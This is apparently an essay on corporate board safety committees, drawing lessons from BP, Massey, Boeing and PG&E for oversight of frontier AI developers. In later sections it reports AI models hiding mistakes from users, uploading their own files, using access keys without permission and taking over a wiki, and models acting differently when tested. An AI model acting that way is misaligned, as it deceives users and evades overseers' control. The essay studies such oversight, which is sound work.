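Some warnings never entered this chain. BP tracked "high potential incidents", meaning events that could easily have become major accidents. There should be many more of these than major incidents, but from 2000 to 2005 Texas City recorded 5 high potential incidents and 14 major ones. In a survey the panel ran after the explosion, 47% of the refinery's operators and 56% of its maintenance workers tended to agree that workers didn't bother to report minor process incidents and near misses. When managers told the committee that high potential incidents across BP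 had fallen from 477 in 2002 to 402 in 2003, the fall could have meant either that safety had improved or that reporting had worsened.

Audits might have caught this, but the auditors were nearly always BP employees and normally spent only a week at a refinery. They mainly checked whether the required management systems existed, rather than whether those systems were making the refinery safer, which is Power's complaint about auditing.

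The panel found "a substantial gulf" between how BP's safety systems performed and how the company thought they performed. It said the board had not ensured that managers put an effective system in place, though it judged the directors against best practice and had no mandate to assign blame. It also acknowledged reading the committee's reports with hindsight.

### An outside expert for the refineries, and a blowout at sea

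The Baker Panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years and report publicly on its progress. BP chose L. Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had sat on the panel. He reported to the board each year on the five US refineries, and BP published his reports. BP's annual reports also described what the safety committee had done. By 2008, BP had a board committee, an outside expert with access to the company, and regular public reports, which together are much of what people now want from AI developers.

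On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused one of the largest oil spills in history. The presidential commission on the disaster found that BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, had made a series of mistakes that revealed systematic failures in managing risk. Managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. Five years after Texas City, people at BP were still celebrating injury records, which don't measure the risk of a major accident.

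Wilson's mandate covered refineries and not drilling, so the blowout doesn't show that his work failed. The safety committee's mandate covered the whole company, but the most detailed independent information it received was about the part of the business where the previous disaster had happened. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers will probably give its directors excellent reports on hacking, and perhaps much poorer ones on biological weapons.

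The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2016) closed a recommendation on BP's board that the agency had made after Texas City. The agency accepted that BP had met the recommendation's aim by other means, citing the committee's regular monitoring of a range of safety indicators, the arrival of several directors with relevant expertise, and the use of an outside expert. These changes are sensible, and some directly answer the Baker Panel's criticisms, but they concern what the committee looked at and who sat on it. The summary does not measure how much safer BP became.

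### Massey's settlement before Upper Big Branch

In July 2007, nearly three years before the disaster at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine, a trust that compensates asbestos victims and owned Massey shares sued the company's directors and officers over pollution and miner safety. Two Massey miners had died in an earlier accident. A West Virginia judge approved a settlement on 25 June 2008. According to the law firm Motley Rice, Massey agreed to create two vice president positions, one for safety practices and one for environmental practices, to improve its monitoring of compliance, and to give shareholders an annual "Corporate Social Responsibility Report".

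Massey also had a board committee for safety, environmental and public policy, which is mentioned in *Mercier et al v. Blankenship et al* (2009), an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia in a second shareholder's suit. Vernon Mercier accused the directors of consciously refusing to oversee the company, which is roughly what a plaintiff must prove under the *Caremark* duty of oversight. A settlement like the one in 2008 usually stops other shareholders from suing over the same conduct, but Mercier argued that it should not stop him because shareholders had received inadequate notice of it. The court dismissed his complaint on 30 September 2009, about six months before the mine exploded. The directors' lawyers at Cravath announced the dismissal in *Shareholder Derivative Action Against Massey Energy Dismissed* (2009).

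Massey's 2007 annual report, as quoted by the law firm Robbins Geller, declared that "a safe mine is a productive mine" and put safety first, production second and measurement third. Federal investigators later found that managers at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine had noted hazards in a book for their own use and left them out of the official book that inspectors and miners could read. Staff also warned people underground when inspectors arrived.

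It is much less clear what the board committee knew. No trial established what its members had read or asked, partly because of how the company's sale affected the claims against them. In 2011 Massey agreed to sell itself to Alpha Natural Resources, another coal company. Shareholders tried to stop the sale, arguing that the board had failed to get full value for claims that its own members had not monitored mine safety. Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* reports that the Delaware court refused to block the deal.

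*In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, a summary by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, gives the reasons, which are discouraging for anyone who hopes that lawsuits will hold directors to account for a disaster. The directors' insurance would pay at most $95 million, about 1% of the $8.5 billion merger. To win damages, shareholders would have to prove that the directors had acted knowingly, but the insurance probably did not cover knowing misconduct, so a stronger case might leave shareholders less money to collect.

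Investors sued Massey over its published statements about safety, and Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re Massey Energy Co Securities Litigation* records a settlement of $265 million in cash. This is one of the better arguments for making companies publish something specific about safety, because investors can later check a claim such as "we put safety first" against the facts, but have no statement to sue over if the company publishes nothing. But the money went to people who had bought Massey's shares, and the threat of such a suit had not made the mine safe.

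In 2015 a jury convicted one director, chairman and chief executive Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he served a year in prison. The jury acquitted him of charges that he had misled investors about safety.

The settlement gave Massey a new executive and a new annual report, but both relied on managers to record hazards where others could see them. Its terms, at least as Motley Rice describes them, did not include an outside inspector who reported to the board. Even a diligent committee that compiled its report from the official records would have left out the hazards in the other book.

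### Boeing before and after its committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the aircraft's nose down. Shareholders inspected hundreds of thousands of pages of Boeing's records and sued its directors for failing to oversee safety.

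The Delaware Court of Chancery let the main claim go ahead in September 2021. As in the Blue Bell case, the judge had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. They alleged that Boeing's board had no committee with direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and that the audit committee's work on risk was mostly financial. The board allegedly set aside no regular time to discuss safety and had no rule requiring managers to report safety problems to it. The shareholders also alleged that directors heard a lot about production schedules and costs, and that after the first crash they mainly heard the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe and did not start their own investigation.

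The case settled two months later for $237.5 million. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* calls the sum "staggering" and notes that the court concluded most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing rather than to the victims' families, who had separate claims against the company.

By then Boeing had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee, in August 2019. Its mandate covers the safe design, manufacture, maintenance and operation of the company's products, and its first chair was a retired admiral. As part of the settlement, Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. Since 2022 its chief aerospace safety officer has published an annual safety report. These changes formally addressed nearly everything the court had criticised.

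On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair, but nobody made the required record, so nobody checked that the bolts were put back. The agency blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. Auditors had repeatedly found problems with the same kind of record in earlier years.

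A month after the blowout, an expert panel appointed under a 2020 federal law published a review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel had done most of its work before the accident, so its findings depend less on hindsight than those of most inquiries. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety, and some staff doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing seems to have had the same gap that Baker's panel found at BP, more than four years after setting up a committee that was supposed to prevent it.

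The committee's supporters could reasonably reply that manufacturing habits at a company with well over 100,000 employees take years to change. The 2024 failure was also far less deadly than the crashes, though partly by luck, because nobody was sitting in the seat next to the hole. No public record shows whether the committee ever discussed the missing paperwork. Boeing's annual safety reports describe programmes and training in some detail, but they don't disclose which problems the directors raised or how managers responded.

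### California's conditions for PG&E

California has gone further than any other government in requiring the kind of committee and report that people propose for AI developers. In November 2018, a PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. For several years before the fire, PG&E had a board committee whose duties included safety. The company filed for bankruptcy two months after the fire, and in July 2019 the state enacted Assembly Bill 1054.

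The law set up a fund to help utilities pay for damage from fires their equipment starts. It also created an annual safety certification. A utility that wants its customers to cover the cost of a fire normally has to prove that it acted reasonably, but if it holds a certification, regulators presume that it did unless someone raises serious doubt.

To qualify, a utility needs an approved plan for preventing wildfires, executive pay that rewards safety, and a board safety committee whose members have relevant experience. The utility must show that it meets these requirements. In one application, PG&E listed five committee members, all independent directors, and attached details of each one's education, training and work in safety. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to prove to a regulator that its committee members know about AI safety.

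The utility must also report every quarter. The current text, which appears in Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 8389*, requires a notification to the state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety and a matching submission to the Public Utilities Commission. PG&E filed an early one in November 2019, as PG&E's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Quarterly Advice Letter* (2019). The law changed the type of document in 2021, which, according to PG&E (2021), altered its format but not its content. In its notification for the second quarter of 2026, PG&E (2026) lists four parts:

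1. the status of its wildfire plan;
2. the recommendations of its latest safety culture assessment;
3. the recommendations its board safety committee made during the quarter;
4. what the company has done about the recommendations in the previous notification.

The third and fourth parts, which cover what the directors asked for and whether they got it, go well beyond a US audit committee report. A similar rule at BP would have made it harder for managers to promise figures on leaks and overdue inspections and never supply them, at least if the committee had formally recommended supplying them.

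The law also provides for filings to be checked. Under an earlier wording, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 8389*, the regulator must audit the matter if it has reason to doubt that a filing is true. Together, the provisions meet almost all of Bovens's definition of accountability, because the company has a legal duty to explain itself to a specialised regulator that can investigate its answers, and it could lose a valuable certification.

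A company can meet documentation requirements and still judge safety risks badly. The California Public Utilities Commission issued PG&E's first safety certification on 23 August 2019, explaining in *Initial Safety Certification* (2019) that the law required it to certify utilities that met "specific documentation criteria". Exactly two months later, a PG&E transmission line started the Kincade Fire in Sonoma County, which burned about 78,000 acres. When PG&E applied again, the commission confirmed that the company met the "minimum requirements" and added that it could still pursue PG&E for any misconduct. PG&E kept its certification even after April 2021, when the commission put it under enhanced oversight because it had not concentrated its tree-trimming on the most dangerous lines.

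In July 2021 a tree touching a PG&E line started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. Six months later, the state issued the company another safety certification. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Statement on Issuance of PG&E Safety Certification* (2022) said the certification meant that PG&E had documented the actions the law required and was "working toward becoming safer", not that it had taken "all possible steps" to prevent fires.

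The regulator deserves some credit for being candid about what its certification means. But PG&E kept its certification through both enhanced oversight and the Dixie Fire, so the threat of losing it puts little pressure on directors. Withholding it would also have had drawbacks, since the state wanted PG&E to be able to borrow money and pay victims. A government that depends on a few AI developers could be just as reluctant to use its strongest penalty.

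There is little independent evaluation. California's state auditor reported in March 2022 that the office had approved wildfire plans even though some utilities had not shown that they were prioritizing the right work. That criticism is about the plans, and nobody seems to have published a study of whether the quarterly notices changed what PG&E's committee recommended or what managers did. PG&E has since reported far fewer fires starting on its lines, largely because it set its equipment to cut power almost instantly when something touches a line. The committee may have pressed for that change, or engineers and regulators may have brought it about without the committee.

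A researcher could learn more than is currently known by reading all the notices since 2019, counting the committee's recommendations, judging how specific they were, and checking how many managers had carried out by the next quarter. If the recommendations were vague, or matched what managers already planned to do, the process would look ceremonial. Many specific requests that cost money would suggest the opposite. However, the rule covers only recommendations, so a committee can avoid disclosure by raising its concerns informally.

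### Why four disasters say little about whether committees work

These cases, like Enron's, are here because something went wrong, so they don't show that safety committees are useless. When a committee notices a dangerous valve in time, no presidential commission investigates the company, which may never learn that it avoided an explosion.

Suppose 1,000 companies run hazardous plants and 500 of them have safety committees, which they set up because their work is more dangerous. Without the committees, 4% of those 500 would have a disaster in the next ten years, compared with 2% of the other 500. Suppose also that a committee halves the risk.

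| | Companies with a committee | Companies without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of companies | 500 | 500 |
| Disasters if nobody had a committee | 20 | 10 |
| Disasters that happen | 10 | 10 |
| Disasters prevented | 10 | 0 |

In this example, committees prevent ten disasters. But someone who compared the two groups would find ten disasters in each and conclude that committees made no difference. Someone who read only the ten inquiries into companies with committees would think even less of committees, because every one they read about failed.

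Likewise, years without a disaster do not prove that a safety committee works. More than four years passed between Boeing creating its committee and the blowout over Oregon. The Baker Panel warned that time without an accident is "not necessarily an indication that all is well" and can make people complacent.

The same committee oversaw all five of BP's US refineries, but the panel found a very open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, in Washington state, and a poor one at Texas City. A shared committee cannot explain that difference, so managers and habits at each refinery presumably mattered more. Still, all five refineries had serious weaknesses, which a better committee might have reduced at every site.

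Inquiries also tend to find the kind of failure they look for. The Chemical Safety Board asked for a review of BP's corporate oversight and safety culture, and the review panel found problems with both.

### Where the warnings stopped

The cases are more reliable as evidence of how information gets lost, because many of the relevant documents date from before the accidents. Hindsight may have affected which documents investigators chose, but it did not affect what people wrote in them. The cases show how a committee can miss a warning, but not how often that happens.

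| Where the warning stopped | Case | What a charter or report could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers did not report it | BP, Texas City | Little, unless the committee surveys staff or hears from them directly |
| Managers kept it out of the official records | Massey | Almost nothing without outside inspection |
| Managers merged it into a company-wide average | BP, Texas City | Require separate figures for each site |
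| It reached directors alongside a misleading measure | BP, Texas City | Specify measures of the danger itself |
| Managers promised to follow it up and did not | BP, Texas City | Require progress on earlier requests, as California does |
| Directors had no regular occasion to ask | Boeing before 2019 | Give a committee the job and a schedule |
| The outside expert's remit excluded that part of the business | BP, Deepwater Horizon | Match outside reviews to all the serious dangers |

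A charter can fairly easily address most of the problems in the lower part of the table. For instance, an AI developer's charter could entitle the committee to see test results for each model, including versions used only inside the company, and not just a summary of average performance. It could also require managers to answer each of the committee's earlier requests in writing.

The first two problems are harder because the information is already missing by the time a director could ask for it. At BP, some workers feared blame, and others saw small fires so often that they stopped thinking of them as warnings. An engineer who has often seen a model behave strangely without consequences could react the same way. A director would not notice this from reports alone, but might by regularly talking to junior staff without their managers present. The committee would have to decide to hold these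 conversations and keep holding them in years when nothing went wrong.

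## How catastrophic risk changes what a charter and a report can do

Engineers broadly agree on what makes a refinery or an aircraft safe, so investigators could compare what directors at BP and Boeing did with what they should have done. AI researchers have no such agreement about frontier models. Catastrophic risk also differs from financial reporting in how often failures happen, who suffers from them and how much a company can safely publish. People have proposed partial remedies for most of these problems. A company could write many of them into its safety committee's charter or report, but none is reliable.

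### Thresholds that the company writes itself

When a company breaks accounting rules and has to restate its accounts, researchers can count that as a failure of the audit committee. Safety committees have no common rules like these, so if one approves a model that half the experts in the field consider too dangerous, nobody can prove that it made a mistake.

The usual substitute is the company's own safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines levels of dangerous capability, such as "High" and "Critical", and the safeguards each level requires. A committee could report which levels each new model reached and whether the safeguards were ready before release. Readers could check the report against the published framework, and California could seek a fine if the company had not followed it.

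But the company can also change the text. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people and chose to rely on usage rules and monitoring instead, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, which relays a Fortune article. OpenAI also said it might release a model with critical risks if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. One safety researcher thought the change on persuasion was reasonable because such risks are hard to measure in advance. After the revision, though, a committee reporting on compliance could truthfully have reported full compliance without mentioning persuasion, which it would previously have had to discuss.

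Freezing the thresholds would probably be worse, since developers keep discovering new dangers. In a 2026 statement quoted by thezvi, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework.

A charter could instead borrow a rule from accounting. A company that voluntarily changes an accounting policy normally has to restate earlier years' figures under the new policy, so investors can see how much of a rise in profit comes from the change. A developer that changed its thresholds could report for a year how each model scored under both the old and new thresholds. The committee would have to approve the change and publish its reasons.

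This would make it harder to loosen a threshold quietly, but it wouldn't help if the tests were poor. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that Apollo Research and OpenAI found models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. A model that does this could pass under both versions. Readers also couldn't use the results to rank companies, because one company may rate a risk "High" that another would rate "Medium".

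### What ten clean years prove

Even with perfect thresholds, outsiders would struggle to tell a good committee from a bad one by its results. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year under a careful committee and a 5% chance under a careless one. Its chance of going ten years without a disaster is about 90% (0.99¹⁰) under the careful committee and about 60% (0.95¹⁰) under the careless one.

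Someone might start out thinking that a particular committee is equally likely to be either kind. After ten clean years, the odds that it is the careful kind would be 90 to 60, a probability of about 60%, which is barely better than a guess. It would take about 71 clean years to be 95% sure.

A disaster would be more informative, but not conclusive. It is five times as likely in any year under the careless committee, so someone who started from even odds should still see a one in six chance that the committee was careful but unlucky.

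Studies of audit committees avoid this problem because they cover many companies. If 4,000 listed companies each had a 5% chance of restating their accounts in a given year, researchers would have about 200 restatements a year to study. Six AI developers that each had a 1% annual chance of disaster would together average one disaster about every 17 years, so it would take more than 3,000 years to collect 200.

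These percentages are illustrative. If the real risks were much higher, evidence would accumulate faster. But it would also go out of date, because a company's record with its 2026 models may be a poor guide to the risks of the models it builds in 2030. The directors of a careless committee can therefore expect to retire with a clean record, and they and everyone else may never learn that they were careless.

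### Near misses and who counts them

Other dangerous industries have few disasters to study, so they study near misses. Suppose an AI developer has 50 near misses for every disaster. The two committees would then look very different within ten years, at least if their companies noticed every near miss.

| | Careful committee | Careless committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disasters expected in ten years | 0.1 | 0.5 |
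| Near misses expected in ten years | 5 | 25 |
| Share of near misses the company notices | 90% | 20% |
| Near misses it can report | 4.5 | 5 |

*All figures are invented.*

A company with a careless committee probably also monitors its models less, which in this example removes almost all of the difference. BP's Texas City refinery had a similar problem, since it recorded fewer high-potential incidents than major ones.

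Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. They noted that existing AI incident databases covered only tangible harm from systems already in use.

OpenAI now publishes something fairly close to near misses. It introduced the process on 16 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes how a case moves through the process:

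1. Any employee can flag a possible incident to the safety and alignment teams.
2. Investigators establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it.
3. If the case needs little further work, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12.
4. More complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside, have no fixed timetable.

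The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face would have gone on the track with no deadline, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI's deadlines are therefore firmest for the least important cases.

The process is still a clear improvement. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. The six cases it published with the framework show how slow that was. OpenAI discovered them between 16 April and 9 August, according to Financial Express, so the public learned of them 38 to 153 days later.

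In one case, a model correctly answered a question about large lakes and then, when asked for a source, uploaded its own file to the internet to cite. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, dates what appears to be the same incident to October 2025. If it is the same incident, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it and almost four more to disclose it.

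A made-up citation about lakes harms nobody, but in other cases models put instructions into their own summaries to hide mistakes from users, or used an access key without permission. Researchers fear more serious versions of this behavior from more capable systems. Nobody yet knows whether the minor incidents predict the serious ones, and at BP, falling injury rates did not predict the company's explosions.

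OpenAI also chooses the cases, since its senior safety and alignment leaders decide what to investigate. The company warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment happens. There are signs that it happens, or at least goes undisclosed, much more often than the published cases suggest. On 4 September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, in an episode involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation, and the state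 may not count incidents the way OpenAI does.

A committee report could make this kind of selection easier to spot by stating how many incidents employees had flagged, how many the company had investigated and published, and what share of its models' activity it had monitored. The committee could also ask someone outside management to reread a random sample of the unpublished cases. If several turned out to be serious, readers would know that the published cases made the company's record look better than it was. But the sample would include only flagged incidents, and a manager who wants a lower total can discourage people from flagging them.

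### Harm to people who hold no shares

Better information may not lead to safer decisions, because the people who read a committee's report may accept the risk. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and a new model would add $20 billion to its value. The model also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $50 trillion of harm to other people.

| | Expected gain or loss |
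| --- | --- |
| Shareholders' gain from the release | About +$20 billion |
| Shareholders' loss from a disaster | −$1 billion |
| Everyone else's loss from a disaster | −$50 billion |

The shareholders gain about $19 billion, while the world as a whole is $31 billion worse off. A committee that served only its shareholders would approve the release. It could publish the whole calculation in its report, and the shareholders would have good reason to re-elect its members. When a company's accounts are false, by contrast, shareholders are often among the main victims, so it makes sense to give them the facts and a vote.

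OpenAI's certificate of incorporation partly deals with this by telling directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. Most other companies would need to give somebody else the standing to question the committee. Kolt and colleagues suggest government bodies that can keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what they learn and remain impartial. They accept that governments don't yet have this combination. (Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal is not entirely an outsider's view of what developers should have to disclose.)

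As a smaller step, a company could by itself adopt a charter that lets listed public bodies, such as a health agency, a legislative committee or a state attorney general, put questions to its safety committee. The committee's report would print each question with the answer or the reason for not answering. British audit committees have a similar duty to give reasons when they refuse shareholders' audit requests.

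This would let outsiders ask questions but not impose consequences, and Bovens requires both. The company could also remove any body it found awkward from the list. Most of the people at risk would have no representative on it. In OpenAI's case, Delaware's Attorney General represents "all of humanity", but only people in Delaware vote for her.

### What a company should keep secret

Some facts about catastrophic risk are dangerous to publish. An account of how a model nearly helped someone make a pathogen could help the next person to try, and a detailed description of a safeguard could show people how to get around it. A description of how a company trains its models could also help its rivals. Audit committees rarely have to worry that their reports will help someone cause a catastrophe.

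A developer could write two reports for different readers. Kolt and colleagues propose that only governments receive details of training runs and planned uses, while information about risks, incidents and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to other developers that share their own. They concede that the two kinds of information overlap, since a new method of making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

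METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, after the companies approved which confidential details it could include.

An outsider can't tell whether a company removed a passage to protect the public or to protect itself. Companies can exploit that doubt, as in Dye's model of disclosure. A committee could reduce it by describing in general terms what it had left out and why, and by having someone who had read the full version state that the public one wasn't misleading. Readers would still have to trust that person, but a false statement could damage his or her reputation.

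The US nuclear industry is a good argument for going further and publishing almost nothing. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. Each company also has a strong reason to care about the others' safety, since another bad accident could threaten the whole industry.

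This system lets engineers admit mistakes to people who understand the work without the mistakes becoming public. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, partly because disclosure could discourage companies from sharing information voluntarily. US plants have become much more reliable since 1979, but it is difficult to say how much of that is due to INPO, because the NRC became stricter over the same period.

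The case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania suggests that confidential criticism needs to be backed by the power to enforce it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had criticised the plant's management privately for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty, and the utility's top executives left only after the shutdown.

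AI developers have no regulator that could close them down in this way. They also compete fiercely, whereas most American utilities had regional monopolies in the 1980s and little to lose by sharing their methods. In confidential reviews, AI developers might well speak more frankly, but they could also agree to tolerate the same risks. A sensible compromise would keep the details confidential and publish the date of each review, the number of serious findings and the number still unresolved a year later.

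### Outside assessors without an auditing profession

Financial auditors belong to a licensed profession, investors can sue them, and a federal board inspects their work. AI safety has no comparable profession to supply the external auditor or evaluator that the White House Accord calls for.

OpenAI's main attempt so far is a set of agreements that place outside researchers inside the company. It announced them on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

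| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees it can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication of results on internal-only models |
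| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors see things that outsiders rarely do, including unreleased models and, in some cases, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week pilot doesn't provide it.

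Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A nervous employee is unlikely to report a problem that way. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

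Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The criticism is mostly fair, although a company can also withhold documents from its financial auditor. But an auditor that can't get enough evidence can qualify its opinion or refuse to give one, which is a serious problem for a listed company. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, but OpenAI can keep selling its models whatever Transluce writes.

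The Transluce agreement gives OpenAI's safety committee a role in resolving disputes about access or redactions. These disputes start with OpenAI's staff and can go up to executives and the committee, and Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, which should be valuable to a committee that otherwise gets most of its information from management. Its members could show that the arrangement worked by reporting how many disputes reached them and how often they sided with Transluce.

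The rules on conflicts of interest are mixed. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". In auditing, such rules exist mainly to stop auditors from going easy on a client. AI companies also worry that assessors will take secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the assessors work, which would protect secrets but might inhibit the assessors.

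Goodfire has the most obvious potential conflict. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and says the arrangement looks much like contract work.

OpenAI has given outside evaluators more freedom to publish since the summer. When METR (2026) evaluated its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Under the new terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

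*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September also give developers time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, but it would be harder to justify for a finding that the company had ignored its own rules.

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in thezvi. This is the largest gap in what they will examine. Such a check would be the closest equivalent to a financial audit, and probably also the easiest of these jobs. Checking whether the company ran the tests it promised before the promised date mostly takes access to records, whereas working out whether a model would secretly resist its developers is a research problem.

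A charter could deal with part of this by copying what Sarbanes-Oxley did for auditors. The committee, not management, would hire the assessors, set their scope and approve any refusal of access. At least one assessor would check whether the company followed its own framework and state a conclusion. The committee's report would name the assessors and list the refusals. Managers would probably still influence the choice of assessors, as they did with auditors even after the law took that choice away from them. A nonprofit with a few dozen researchers couldn't pay damages on the scale of a catastrophe, so suing a negligent assessor would protect outsiders less than suing an audit firm protects investors.

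### Reports that can't wait a year

OpenAI discovered an incident in April 2026. A committee that reported every March would not have told the public about it for eleven months, and by then the company might have replaced the model. Mining companies, by contrast, must report an imminent danger order within four business days.

Prat's argument for delay applies to the committee's decisions, but not to facts such as test results. A charter could therefore require the company to publish such facts quickly and the committee's votes and reasons later, in the annual report.

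| Event | Publish within days | Leave for the annual report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model reaches a danger threshold | The threshold and the safeguards in place | How the committee voted, and why |
| The company changes a threshold | The old and new wording | How models scored under each |
| An incident affects outsiders | What the company knows so far | The cause and what managers changed |
| The company refuses an assessor access | The request and the refusal | The effect on the assessor's conclusions |
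| Managers act against the committee's decision | That they did so | Both sides' reasons |

Reports triggered only by events aren't enough, because a dangerous model could spend months inside the company without a release to trigger one. METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* to assess companies periodically for a similar reason. Somebody also has to decide that an event has happened, and a company that would rather not publish can delay that decision by continuing to investigate. A fixed deadline for the first notice, even an incomplete one, would help limit the delay. California already gives large developers 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, so publishing a notice the same day would take little extra work.

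Too many notices would also be a problem. If a company published one every week, most readers would stop opening them, and its lawyers would soon reuse the same wording each time. The annual report would still have to explain which of the year's events had worried the directors most.

### One entry, written two ways

The company, the model and all the figures in the following entries are invented. The first entry is typical of what US audit committees publish, and a reader could learn almost nothing from it.

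> **This invented entry shows the empty form.** The committee met six times during the year. It received regular briefings on safety, discussed evaluation results with management and outside experts, and reviewed the release of Model K. The committee is satisfied that the company followed its safety framework.

The informative version covers the same release. A dishonest company could make up these details too, but an employee or assessor could contradict a date or a vote much more easily than a statement that the committee "is satisfied".

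> **This is an invented example of an informative entry.** On 3 March, staff told the committee that Model K had completed 4 of 12 simulated attacks on industrial control systems. The company's threshold, unchanged since the previous June, is 3. Management proposed to release the model on 20 March with a filter to block requests for help with such attacks. The committee hired an outside assessor, who got past the filter in 9 of 200 attempts. Members voted 3 to 1 to hold the release. The dissenting member argued that competing models already offered the same help. Management rebuilt the filter, the assessor got past it once in 200 new attempts, and the committee approved release on 2 May. Management refused to show the assessor staff messages about the release date, and the committee did not overrule the refusal. Management has also not yet supplied the figures on unmonitored internal use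 that the committee requested last year. This entry omits the attack methods, which are in the version sent to the state regulator.

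## What the record of OpenAI's committee shows, 2024 to 2026

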